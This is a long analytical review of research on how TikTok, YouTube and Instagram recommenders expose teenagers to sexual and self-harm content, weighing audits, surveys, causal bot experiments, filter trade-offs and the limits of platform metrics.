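By contrast, the accounts in a test published in December 2026 gave TikTok clear signals. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, created six accounts for 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. According to *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos…* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and recorded 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling.

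*Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, summarises the group's results. Within eight minutes, one account received harmful "looksmaxxing" content, which urges boys to improve their looks by extreme means. Another received content about suicide or self-harm within five minutes. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. After the researchers used the accounts to simulate growing body anxiety, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm.

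The ratio of 19 is hard to interpret without the starting number, since it could mean a rise from one post to 19 or from 50 to 950. The test also concerned body image and self-harm, so it adds nothing to the evidence on sexual videos. It is useful here because it followed the same accounts as they signalled more interest, and reported that the feed became worse. That is evidence of how TikTok responds to a worried teenager, but it does not show what TikTok recommends to a boy who only scrolls.

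Saffari and Pierri also found a rate of about one in four, for 13-year-olds who had shown no interest in anything. This doesn't show that signalling an interest makes no difference, because the two rates measure different things. The campaign group counted posts that broke TikTok's rules, while about half of the videos that Saffari and Pierri's labeller flagged for 13-year-olds were in categories that TikTok allows for adults.

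### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The methods behind the passive results don't support ranking the platforms, even though the results side by side may seem to show that TikTok is worse than YouTube and that the Chinese apps are the safest.

| | Pause on each video | Who judged | What counted | Rate for minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eltaher and colleagues | About 20 seconds | People | Anything against three platforms' combined rules, including spam | 15% on YouTube and 7.8% on TikTok, age 13 |
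| Saffari and Pierri | Up to a second | A general AI model | 13 categories from TikTok's rules | 24% to 28% on TikTok, age 13 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 to 8 seconds | An AI model trained for the task | Harmful videos featuring or aimed at teenagers | 6.1% on Douyin and Kwai, stated ages 14 to 17 |

The measured rate depends heavily on how a study defines harm. If Eltaher and colleagues had counted only videos of medium or high severity, their rate for YouTube would have been about 0.5% instead of 15%. The labelling method also matters. When Saffari and Pierri gave their AI model the full video instead of eight still frames with the caption and transcript, its rates rose by 3 to 12 percentage points.

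How long an account stays on each video affects what the recommender shows next. An account that watches every video for 20 seconds appears mildly interested in everything. If an account leaves every video within a second, it appears to reject everything, and TikTok might respond by showing a wider range of videos, including more provocative ones, or by showing whatever is most popular. Neither account behaves like a real teenager, who watches some videos to the end and skips others.

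Rates also vary by place and time. On TikTok, Eltaher and colleagues found a rate of 7.83% for a 13-year-old, about a third of the rate in the French winter feeds, but the French rate had fallen to 9.5% by April. Edelson, scoring by hand in 2024, found almost nothing suggestive in a 13-year-old's TikTok feed, even though she watched whatever suggestive videos appeared. TikTok may have begun showing more suggestive videos since then, or Edelson may have defined "suggestive" more strictly.

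Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems because the definitions and labellers stay the same, but their results on age still conflict. Eltaher and colleagues found more harmful videos at age 13 than at 18, Saffari and Pierri found fewer at 13 than at 19 in Italy and Sweden, and Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern. If all three teams labelled the same few hundred videos, the differences between their labels would show how much of the conflict comes from labelling and how much from the feeds.

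## Harm to people who did not look for the material

Test accounts record what a feed contains, but researchers have to ask real people how often they come across sexual material they did not look for and how it affects them.

### How many young people see it

Two recent British surveys, Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) and the Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026), asked teenagers what they had seen in the previous weeks or months. A third, the Children's Commissioner's *Sex is kind of broken now* (2025), asked young people in England what they had seen at any point in their lives. Meta also surveyed Instagram users in 2021, and Rozen (2026) reported one result for Reuters after it appeared in a California court filing.

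| Source | Who answered | Period | What they had seen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Ages 11–17, UK | Four weeks, late 2025 | Pornography online | 11% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Ages 13–17, England and Wales | 12 months, 2026 survey | Sexually violent content on social media | 19% |
| Children's Commissioner | Ages 16–21, England | Ever, as of May 2025 | Pornography, by accident | 59% |
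| Meta, from Rozen | Instagram users aged 13–15 | Probably one week, 2021 | Unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram | Nearly 20% |

Only the Children's Commissioner and Meta asked specifically about material that people had not looked for. The other two figures include people who searched for it. Ofcom also asked children how they had come across one harmful item, and only 1% said they had searched for it. But those answers cover every kind of harmful content, including bullying and hatred, which few people search for, so the share for pornography alone could be much higher.

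The 59% is probably a share of the 70% who had ever seen pornography online, which would mean that about 41% of all respondents had come across it by accident. Only 35% said they had looked for it. The Commissioner's 2023 report had put accidental exposure at 38%. A rise of 21 points in two years is surprisingly fast because respondents were reporting on their whole lives, and many in the two surveys were born in the same years. More young people may have come across pornography by accident since 2023, but differences in who answered the surveys could also explain part of the rise. The 2025 survey used a paid online panel of 1,020 people.

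The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 10,000 teenagers. The share who said they had seen sexually violent content fell from 25% in 2025 to 19% in 2026, after the child safety duties in the UK's Online Safety Act took effect. The charity says its survey can't establish whether the act caused the fall. In Ofcom's survey, the share of children who recalled seeing content from the most serious legal category, which includes pornography, was 30% before the duties and 31% after. Eating disorder content was the largest part of that category, so exposure to pornography could have fallen even though the overall share did not.

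### Meta's survey of Instagram users

According to Meta's figure, nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen "nudity or sexual images on Instagram" that they did not want to see. The figure appeared in a March 2025 deposition of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

Rozen does not say what period the nudity question covered. Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026) reports that 8.4% of the same age group had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, in the past week. After Babel's *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* quotes court papers in which 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days, so the nudity question probably covered a week too. If so, the rate was far higher than Ofcom's 11% over four weeks, though "nudity or sexual images" covers much more than pornography.

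Slides from Instagram (2024), filed in another lawsuit, appear to describe the same survey and give its dates as June 27 to July 8, 2021. According to the slides, Instagram's existing tracking focused on experiences that broke its policies, while the new survey also covered other bad experiences. An image could therefore count as unwanted in the survey without breaking any rule, in which case it would not be counted in the violative view rate.

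Mosseri called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". He also testified that most sexually explicit images reached people through private messages. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but *Understanding and Combatting Youth Experiences of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse* offers some independent support. Published by ASCL, a British association of school leaders, it also identifies Instagram's direct messages and group chats as routes for unwanted sexual content. Edelson's test accounts, however, received sexual videos in Reels without exchanging any messages. The published figure does not separate the two routes.

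### Feeds, messages and pornography sites

Knowing which platform someone saw an image on is not enough to establish how it reached them. In the Commissioner's survey, 45% said they had seen pornography on X, compared with 35% on dedicated pornography sites, 29% on Snapchat, 23% on Instagram, 22% on TikTok and 15% on YouTube. But a 16-year-old girl in the Commissioner's focus group described strangers adding people to Snapchat group chats and sending explicit stickers, which does not involve recommended videos. Separately, 31% of respondents (38% of girls and 25% of boys) had been sent or shown explicit images of the sender.

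Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) used software to track the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. During that time, 8% visited a pornography site, and 5% arrived from a search engine at least once. So at most about 3% reached these sites only by other routes, such as links or typed addresses, and some of those visits were presumably deliberate too.

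A visit did not always mean the child saw pornography. The software counted any page open for at least a second as a visit, including pages that only asked for proof of age, and 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. About 4% of the children visited a site with no age check, where they probably saw pornography.

Ofcom concludes that children were deliberately seeking pornography, while the Commissioner concludes that they mostly find it by accident. Both can be right, because children usually open pornography sites on purpose, while accidental exposure seems to happen mostly on social platforms, and the tracking software did not record what appeared in children's feeds. The Commissioner's respondents were also older and were recalling a longer period.

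### How people react

*Exposure to Sexually Explicit Materials and Feelings after Exposure among Adolescents* covers 3,364 people aged 11 to 16 in nine European countries who had seen sexually explicit material and said how they felt afterwards. Of these, 31% had been upset, 40% neither happy nor upset, and 29% happy. About a fifth of those who had seen such material did not say how they felt, so the share of all who had seen it and were upset could be anywhere from 25% to 45%.

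The share who were upset ranged from 20% in Portugal to 57% in Switzerland. Differences that large suggest a young person's reaction depends on more than the images, though the survey also reached different kinds of teenagers in different countries. Context matters for adults too, as it did for the Amharic-speaking woman who came across sexual videos while looking for a religious song before her prayers.

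The averages also combine people who had looked for the material with people who had not. Suppose half had looked for it and 10% of them were upset. Then 52% of the others must have been upset for the overall figure to be 31%. The real proportions could differ, but if people who look for such material are less often upset by it, the 31% understates how often it upset people who had not looked for it.

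Ofcom found that the share of 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen something inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable fell from 29% in spring 2025 to 24% at the end of the year. When Ofcom asked how children had responded to a particular harmful item of any kind, 47% said they had ignored it or scrolled past, 15% had told an adult, and 12% had reported it to the platform. The share of 11- and 12-year-olds who told an adult rose from 9% to 21%.

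Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) found the opposite trend for sexual experiences online. Thorn, an American charity that fights child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,000 people aged 9 to 17. Preteens were less likely than in past years to tell someone or get help in person, often because they feared shame and judgement. Both results can be true, because a child may readily tell a parent about bullying but not about a sexual video. A child who hides such an experience may also leave it out of a survey, which would make the reported exposure rates too low.

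### Attitudes, behaviour and the problem of cause

The Children's Commissioner also asked whether people agreed that girls who at first refuse sex can then "be persuaded" to have it.

| | Had seen pornography | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Girls who agreed | 54% | 46% |
| Boys who agreed | 41% | 30% |

The Commissioner suggests a link between pornography and this belief. The differences are 8 points for girls and 11 for boys, but the margins of error are about as large because only around 230 girls and 95 boys in the sample had not seen any pornography. The statement is also ambiguous, since people who agree may approve of persuading girls or may be describing what they have seen happen. The second reading would help explain why girls agreed more often than boys. One 16-year-old in the focus group said people could understand "persuasion" as a threat.

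People who first saw pornography by age 11 also rated their self-esteem lower on average (3.52) than those who first saw it later (3.81). But early exposure was more common among young people who had a disability, special educational needs or a social worker, and any of these could be associated with lower self-esteem for reasons unrelated to pornography.

Disability, for example, could explain part of the 0.29-point gap the survey found. About 31% of the sample had a disability. Around 36% of them had seen pornography by age 11, compared with 22% of the rest, so people with a disability made up about 42% of the early group and 27% of the later one. If they rated themselves 0.8 points lower on average for reasons unrelated to pornography, that alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.12 points, about two-fifths of the total. The rest could come from other such factors or from early exposure.

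Larger surveys also struggle to separate cause from effect if they question each person only once. For *Adolescents' Online Pornography Exposure and Its Relationship to Sociodemographic and Psychopathological Correlates* (2021), Andrie, Sakou and colleagues surveyed 10,930 pupils aged 14 to 17 in six European countries about pornography, internet use and psychological symptoms. A sample of that size can detect small associations, but it can't show whether pornography made pupils unhappy or unhappy pupils watched more of it.

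Much of the research on behaviour also measures intentional viewing rather than the exposure a recommender causes. In *Associations Between Sexualized Media Consumption, Sexual Double Standards, and Sexual Coercion Perpetration*, a Dutch study, sexually active teenagers reported how often they had *intentionally* watched explicit material in the past six months. A teenager who had seen only what a feed recommended should have answered "never". Such studies' findings about sexual coercion therefore provide little evidence about people who did not look for the material.

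Reviews can further blur the distinction between accidental and deliberate exposure. *Exposure to Pornography and Adolescent Sexual Behavior* defines exposure as any contact with explicit media "with the intent of sexual arousal", but also accepts studies that leave the term undefined. It is stricter about outcomes, and for sexual aggression, for example, includes only studies that measured forced or coerced penetrative sex. That makes the outcomes easier to compare, but an average across such studies would still not separate the effect of one accidental clip from that of years of deliberate viewing.

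Longitudinal studies, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, can at least establish what came first. Researchers can compare teenagers who held similar attitudes at 13 and see whether those who had seen more pornography held different ones at 15. Even then, a teenager who reached puberty early or had older friends might have both seen more and changed faster. One video may also have a different effect from a feed full of them. Someone who first sees pornography by accident may later look for it, which a 17-year-old in the Commissioner's focus group thought was common. If she is right, sorting teenagers into those who sought pornography and those who did not would hide part of the effect of accidental exposure.

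An experiment could avoid most of these problems, but researchers can't ethically show pornography to randomly chosen 13-year-olds. A platform could ethically give a random half of its teenage accounts a stricter filter instead, and survey both halves over the following year. Any lasting difference between the halves would be good evidence of how the recommendations had affected teenagers.

### The people in the videos

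A recommender can also harm the people who appear in the videos it recommends. Engineers have tried to replace watch time with better measures of satisfaction, but all of these rely on data from viewers. A recommender that measured viewer satisfaction perfectly would still give a high rank to an intimate video posted without consent if its audience enjoyed it.

Recommendations can harm people who never looked for the material, including the children whose home movies YouTube recommended to a sexual audience in Brazil. A child can lose control over who watches without receiving a message or even knowing about the audience. The family may see only a rising view count and take it for success. Limiting recommendations later does not remove copies that strangers have already saved.

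Attention from strangers can also lead to contact. TIME reports that three American advocacy groups surveyed Instagram users aged 13 to 15. Among those who had received unwanted messages, nearly 60% said they believed the senders were adults, and nearly 40% said the sender wanted a sexual or romantic relationship. Meta called the survey biased. The figures don't show how the senders found these teenagers, so it is unclear how much recommendations contributed, if at all.

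Adults and teenagers whose intimate videos spread without their consent face another difficulty, because moderators can rarely tell from the footage whether the person agreed to its publication. YouTube, Instagram and TikTok forbid pornography, so they can remove an explicit video without knowing whether the person consented. A platform that allows pornography usually has to hear from the person shown, who must first discover that the video exists. By then, the recommender may have already caused most of the harm. If a video gets 90% of its views in the first two days, removing it on the third day prevents at most 10% of them.

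People can use AI to make a sexual video of someone who has never made one. In the Commissioner's survey, 39% of those who had seen pornography believed some of it was AI-generated. Girls in the focus group worried about people pasting a real person's face onto someone else's body.

Victims of violence can suffer a similar loss of control. Among teenagers who told the Youth Endowment Fund that they had been violent, 18% said someone had filmed the violence and posted it on social media. The share was 54% when the victim had needed medical treatment.

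### When filters hide too much

A platform can reduce all these harms by blocking more videos, but stricter filters also hide useful ones. Sexual health lessons are especially vulnerable because they use many of the same words and images as sexual videos. Suppose a platform has a million videos, of which 10,000 are sexual and 5,000 are sexual health lessons. With invented error rates, a moderate and a strict filter might compare as follows:

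| | Moderate filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual videos that get through | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Health lessons blocked | 500 (10%) | 2,500 (50%) |
| Other harmless videos blocked | 1,970 (0.2%) | 9,850 (1%) |

The strict filter lets through a tenth as many sexual videos and blocks only about 1.2% of harmless ones, but it hides half of the health lessons. The low overall rate understates the harm to teenagers who need those lessons, because other harmless videos can't replace them.

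Such a teenager may turn to pornography instead. In the Commissioner's survey, 23% agreed that pornography is a source of sex and relationship education for young people, and a 17-year-old in the focus group said some people watch it to find out what sex looks like. The Commissioner wants better lessons in schools, which would also make teenagers less dependent on what a filter lets through.

Under a rule for teenagers announced in late 2025, Meta removes images and videos that contain nudity or explicit sexual activity but may consider exceptions for medical and educational content. The exceptions help only if the software or a reviewer recognises the content as medical or educational. The UK's Online Safety Act excludes text from its definition of pornographic content, so a written guide to contraception is less likely to be wrongly blocked than a video demonstrating the same thing.

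Adults lose access to lawful speech when a platform applies a filter meant for children to everyone, or mistakes an adult for a child. Age checks can reduce the need to filter everyone, but they require adults to prove their age and do not stop every teenager. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 32% of teenagers said they had got around a check to reach restricted content. Ofcom put the figure at only 5% for 13- to 17-year-olds over the past year, so the answer seems to depend heavily on how the question is asked.

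When a platform's software can't classify a sexual health video, an option with fewer drawbacks would be to keep the video out of teenagers' feeds but leave it in search results, where someone with a question could still find it.

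## How much of the exposure the recommender causes

Critics say recommenders push people towards violating videos they would otherwise never have seen. Platforms and some researchers reply that viewers mostly find what they want. They also argue that test accounts exaggerate the recommender's role because the accounts don't behave like people, as Meta said about the tests of Reels. Settling the dispute would require knowing what people would have watched without the recommendations. Nearly all the research that tries to estimate this is about politics or misinformation rather than sexual content.

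### What volunteers regretted watching

The critics' best-known figure comes from Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), which found that YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos that volunteers reported regretting. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that counted the YouTube videos they watched and let them report any they regretted. Only 1,662 of them reported anything, and they sent 3,362 reports.

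That figure may just reflect how much of what people watch on YouTube is recommended. A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for at least 70% of all watch time. Regret rates are more informative. The volunteers regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching, so the rate for recommended videos was about 45% higher (Mozilla gives 40%).

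Some of that gap may come from who volunteered. People who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations probably distrust recommendations already, and they may be less likely to report a video they searched for and chose. Mozilla acknowledges that its volunteers may not be typical and that many things affect whether someone files a report.

People can also regret watching videos that don't violate any policy. Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and judged that 12.2% of the videos should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. Misinformation was the most common problem in this group, and sexual content was not one of the largest categories.

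Where Mozilla knew what volunteers had watched beforehand, 43.3% of the regretted recommendations were unrelated to those videos. This is the best evidence that volunteers hadn't asked for what they were recommended. But the extension recorded at most the last five pages a volunteer had opened, so some of these recommendations could have come from older viewing.

Volunteers in countries where English is not the main language reported regretting 17.5 videos in 10,000, compared with 11.0 in English-speaking countries. This fits the evidence on Amharic, but the highest rates were in Brazil, Germany and France. A shortage of moderators is a weak explanation for the rates in Germany and France, since YouTube has relatively more moderators for most European Union languages than for English. Mozilla notes that people in different countries may also differ in how readily they report videos.

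### Why counting clicks overstates the effect

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why not every click on a recommendation should be attributed to the recommender. Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat. If they would have searched for a hat anyway, the recommendation saved them a search but did not cause the visit.

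The same problem affects Mozilla's 71%. If the volunteers had replaced each recommended video with one they searched for, and regretted those videos at the rate for searches, 4.3 of every 13.9 regrets from recommendations would have disappeared, or about 22% of all the regrets in the study. If they had closed YouTube instead, the whole 71% would have disappeared. Mozilla's data cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

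The objection is weaker for videos people did not want. A shopper who wants a hat will probably find one without a recommendation, but someone who would rather not see a sexual video is unlikely to search for one. Counting clicks should therefore overstate the recommender's effect less for unwanted videos than for wanted ones.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Studies of browsing records support the view that what people watch depends more on their own preferences than on the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, summarise earlier studies that followed real users for months. On average, people did not watch more radical videos as time passed or as a session went on, and those who watched such videos also tended to visit similar material elsewhere on the web. But browsing records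 show only what people clicked, not what YouTube offered or what the same people would have watched if they had only followed its suggestions.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their bots to supply that missing comparison:

1. They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans on desktop computers and selected 125 sequences of 120 YouTube videos that someone had actually watched. In 93 of these sequences, the person's news viewing was mainly far-right.
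2. Four bots, each signed in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos of a sequence. YouTube then had the same information about all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's remaining 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, one chose at random from the top 30 suggestions there, and one chose at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.
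4. The researchers gave each video a political score based on its channel, and subtracted the score of each rule-following bot from that of the bot copying the person. A positive result meant that the person had chosen more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have delivered.

The difference was positive for all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. Each one added 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 of them would add 0.06 to 0.09, which is large on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, following YouTube's suggestions led to more moderate viewing than their own choices did.

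A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube stops recommending far-right videos after a user stops watching them. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos a centrist person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar suggestions after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to adjust when the bots had first watched 120 far-right videos.

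This experiment provides stronger evidence about cause than a crawl or a browsing record can, but it does not compare YouTube with a version that has no recommender. The people whose viewing the bots copied had used YouTube normally, so they had presumably picked some of their videos from its recommendations. The experiment therefore compares choosing for oneself with accepting whatever YouTube suggests. The political score can also hide extremes, because a far-left video and a far-right one average out to the centre.

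The researchers say their results apply only to YouTube after its 2019 changes, and only to viewing on desktop computers, not phones. To save time, the bots watched each video for half as long as the person had.

### The amplification paradox

When test accounts blindly follow recommendations, the recommender has often led them towards extreme videos, but real viewers mostly reach such videos in other ways. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) call this the amplification paradox and use a simulation to show that both findings can be true.

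Their model has 600 users and 600 videos on five political topics, from far left to far right. Each video has a utility for each user, meaning how much that user values it. Centrist videos have some value for many users, while far-right videos have a high value for a few and almost none for the rest. The recommender uses no information about politics. It finds the ten users whose viewing is most similar to a given user's and suggests 20 videos that those ten have watched.

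In the first simulation, users pick from the suggestions at random, as many test accounts do. Wherever they start, the recommender shows them more and more videos from the two extremes. For users who start with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps.

In the second, users are more likely to pick the videos they value. Centrists now rarely receive or choose extreme videos. Even users who start on the far right watch no more far-right videos than they would if they chose from the whole catalogue according to their own tastes. By that standard, the recommender does not amplify extreme videos, and on average it reduces the number of extreme videos people watch.

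Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the model as something like an existence proof. It shows that a simple recommender can produce both findings, but not that YouTube's works this way. They tried only one set of values for the model's settings. They also note that the effect depends on how niche the videos are, not how extreme they are, so videos about Japanese carpentry could show the same pattern.

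### Whether the political results apply to sexual videos

The model assumes that people choose what they value, which is doubtful for sexual videos. A provocative preview image can lead someone to click and then regret it. Suppose one of 20 suggestions is sexual. A test account choosing at random would open it 5% of the time. A person who found it a tenth as appealing as each of the others would open it 0.5% of the time (0.1/19.1), so the test account would greatly overstate the risk. But if the preview were three times as tempting as the others, a person would open it 13.6% of the time (3/22), and the test account would understate the risk. In a short-video feed, videos start by themselves, so users don't choose which one plays.

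An average over all viewers can also hide the recommender's effect on new users, who matter most here. In a hypothetical group of ten viewers, one would choose 20 sexual videos out of 60, and the other nine would choose none. If all ten followed recommendations instead, the first might see eight and the others one each. The total would fall from 20 to 17, so the recommender would appear to moderate viewing, even though nine of the ten would have seen a sexual video they would never have chosen. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found the largest moderating effect among people who already watched a lot of far-right videos, but a 13-year-old with a new account is more like the nine viewers who would have chosen no sexual videos.

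There is little direct evidence on sexual material. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) tested several algorithms on two collections of works with content warnings, comparing how often warnings appeared in each user's top 100 recommendations and in that user's history. In both collections, a personalised algorithm amplified the warnings least, and it generally recommended fewer such works than the user had chosen before. That agrees with the political results. In one collection, however, every algorithm amplified pornography much more than blood and gore, and the algorithm that recommended the most popular works was the worst overall. Recommendations to new accounts depend most on popularity, so personalisation may protect established users while leaving new ones exposed. These were offline tests on past records, and nobody watched what the algorithms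 recommended.

Bot experiments also treat the supply of videos as fixed, although uploaders have a reason to make whatever the recommender rewards. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2025) compared a year of viewing by 338 American adults with what YouTube channels were producing. Changes in what channels produced drove changes in viewing more than the reverse. For angry language, production and viewing influenced each other among people whose political views became more extreme. The study did not cover sexual videos, but the performers who used Reels to advertise their paid accounts had a similar incentive to make what Instagram would recommend. If a recommender encourages people to upload more sexual videos, a bot experiment won't measure that part of its effect.

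### Opioid myths, five levels deep

An audit of misinformation on YouTube shows that recommendations can lead most viewers away from a type of video while still linking videos of that type closely to one another. In *MYTHTRIAGE*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) studied eight myths about opioid addiction, such as the claim that treating it with medication just replaces one drug with another. They ran 73 searches and found that about 20% of the results supported a myth. In December 2024, they collected the top four recommendations for each video found, then the top four for each of those, and so on for five levels, which produced 342,707 recommendations.

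| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that supported a myth | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Recommendations that opposed a myth | 16.4% | 1.3% |
| Chance that a myth video led to another (staying rate) | 12.7% | 22.2% |
| Chance that a video opposing myths led to one supporting them | 5.4% | 3.3% |

The first row supports the view that recommenders moderate viewing, though YouTube's recommendations moved away from opioids in general rather than correcting the myths. Videos opposing the myths disappeared almost as fast as those promoting them.

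The staying rate rose while the overall share fell because the two figures cover recommendations shown to different viewers. At level 5, hardly any recommendations came from myth videos, so the overall share of 0.3% reflects what people saw beside ordinary videos. Recommendations beside a myth video were at least 60 times as likely to be for another myth video. Even so, a viewer who clicked one of them at random would land on a video that wasn't a myth video nearly four times out of five.

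The crawl used recommendations that were not based on anyone's viewing history, so the rising rate cannot show that continued engagement with myth videos leads to more of them, although Jung and colleagues suggest it does. A more likely explanation is that the myth videos still turning up at level 5 belonged to tight clusters, since more isolated ones would have dropped out at earlier levels. Errors by the software that labelled the videos could also account for some of the 0.3%, because a few false alarms make a large difference at such a low rate.

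The pattern is similar for sexual and disturbing videos on YouTube. The simulated toddler encountered most of the inappropriate videos it saw at the first step, and sexual videos found through Amharic searches had staying rates of 16% to 45%. So recommendations can lead most people away from violating videos while keeping a few people among them.

### Which actions change a feed

If the recommender treats a glance as interest, it can show a viewer more sexual videos even if the viewer never chose one. The evidence on this is mixed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs of new accounts that differed in one respect, such as how long they watched videos about food, pets and other broad interests. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions.

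Watching had a stronger effect than liking or following. Playing the videos of interest four times had a strong effect, but accounts that watched them halfway through, and other videos for a quarter of their length, saw little change. This suggests a brief look may matter less on TikTok than the YouTube Shorts audit implied, since that audit found that differences of a few seconds shifted later recommendations. However, food and pets are common in any feed, so an account that lingers on them gives TikTok little new information. Lingering on something rarer could have a larger effect.

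For accounts that liked videos, the share of videos matching their interests fell at first, then rose sharply after about 1,000 videos and overtook the share for accounts that only watched. But when the researchers requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing. TikTok's website did not seem to record them, even for ordinary users, so the test may have underestimated the effect of both.

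*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) used TikTok's Android app instead of the website. Its software learned by trial and error which actions, such as liking or skipping, brought the feed closer to a chosen subject. TikTok showed it twice as much negative mental-health content as it showed a comparison account. This is evidence of what a determined user can do to a feed, but the software was seeking this content, unlike a teenager who pauses on a video in surprise.

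### Whether the controls work

Platforms often answer complaints about recommendations by pointing to the buttons for rejecting them. Two studies of YouTube's buttons reached very different results.

Liu and colleagues had automated accounts each watch 40 videos on one of four topics, three of them political and the fourth criticism of religion. Each account then tried one way of getting rid of the topic, up to 40 times. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla assigned volunteers to the groups at random and used the control group to measure how many similar videos people would have received anyway.

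| Action | Liu and colleagues: change in unwanted homepage videos | Ricks and McCrosky: unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | −77% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 43% |
| Dislike | −45% for watched videos, −30% for recommended ones | 12% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% | Not tested |
| Do nothing | +32% | Used as the baseline |

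The gap for "Not interested" is the most striking, but repeated presses could explain much of it. If each press removed 11% of the unwanted videos that remained, 18 presses would remove 88%. The automated accounts could press the button up to 40 times on a single topic, which few people would do. The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted every video on the topic, while Mozilla looked for videos similar to the one a volunteer had rejected. Of the roughly 163 million pairs of videos that Mozilla analysed, people judged 44,434 for similarity and a machine-learning model classified the rest.

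Mozilla's results are a better guide to ordinary use than those of Liu and colleagues, which show what sustained effort can achieve. Even that effort had no significant effect on the suggestions beside a playing video, which are the first recommendations someone sees when they arrive from a link.

Many people also don't know the buttons exist. In a survey of American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% had not heard of "Not interested" and about 65% had not heard of "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, one of the less effective options in both studies.

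Neither study tested sexual videos, and YouTube might respond more strongly or more weakly when a viewer rejects one. Either way, viewers can use the controls only after an unwanted video has appeared, so the controls can reduce the staying rate but can't prevent the first exposure.

### Why findings expire

Mosnar and colleagues set out to repeat audits of TikTok that other researchers had published in 2022 and 2024. The work took about nine person-months. One earlier team's code was incomplete, and the link to the other's no longer worked. TikTok had changed its web pages and now showed many more advertisements and livestreams, so Mosnar and colleagues had to rewrite much of the software. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards.

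Tests in early 2025 produced several results that differed from those of earlier audits. Watching videos now affected the feed most, whereas the earlier audits had found that following a creator did. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were about 10% similar, measured by hashtags, compared with about 35% in the 2022 audit. A difference between two test accounts is therefore more likely to be due to chance than it was in 2022.

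TikTok's recommender had probably changed, but so had the methods. In one of the earlier designs, accounts sometimes watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. The results also depended on the measure used. By a strict comparison of hashtags, accounts in different countries received almost entirely different videos, while by a looser one about 65% of the videos matched.

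The TikTok audit in France, Italy and Sweden had the same problem, because some rates under passive scrolling more than halved within a few months. An old audit is still evidence of what a platform did at the time. To show whether a platform has improved, researchers would have to repeat the same test at regular intervals, as Mosnar and colleagues recommend.

### What a violative view rate can hide

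The violative view rate is based on real viewers, so it avoids the problem of artificial behaviour. Mozilla's 2021 report cites a rate of about 17 views in every 10,000 on YouTube, at which someone who watches 100 videos a day would see a violating one about every six days. YouTube's estimate for the second quarter of 2023 was nine to ten views in every 10,000, or one about every ten or eleven days for the same viewer.

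The rate can fall like this even if people watch just as many violating videos as before. If 1,000 of a platform's million views are of violating videos, its rate is ten in 10,000. If a popular new feed then adds a million harmless views, the rate halves to five in 10,000, but there are still 1,000 violating views.

The rate is also an average, so all four of these invented platforms would report about 9.5:

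| Where violating views are concentrated | Group's share of all views | Rate per 10,000 in the group | Rate per 10,000 elsewhere | Violating videos a day for a group member who watches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 100% | 9.5 | None | 0.1 |
| One age group | 10% | 40 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Speakers of one language | 1% | 200 | 7.6 | 2 |
| Viewers inside one cluster | 0.1% | 5,000 | 4.5 | 50 |

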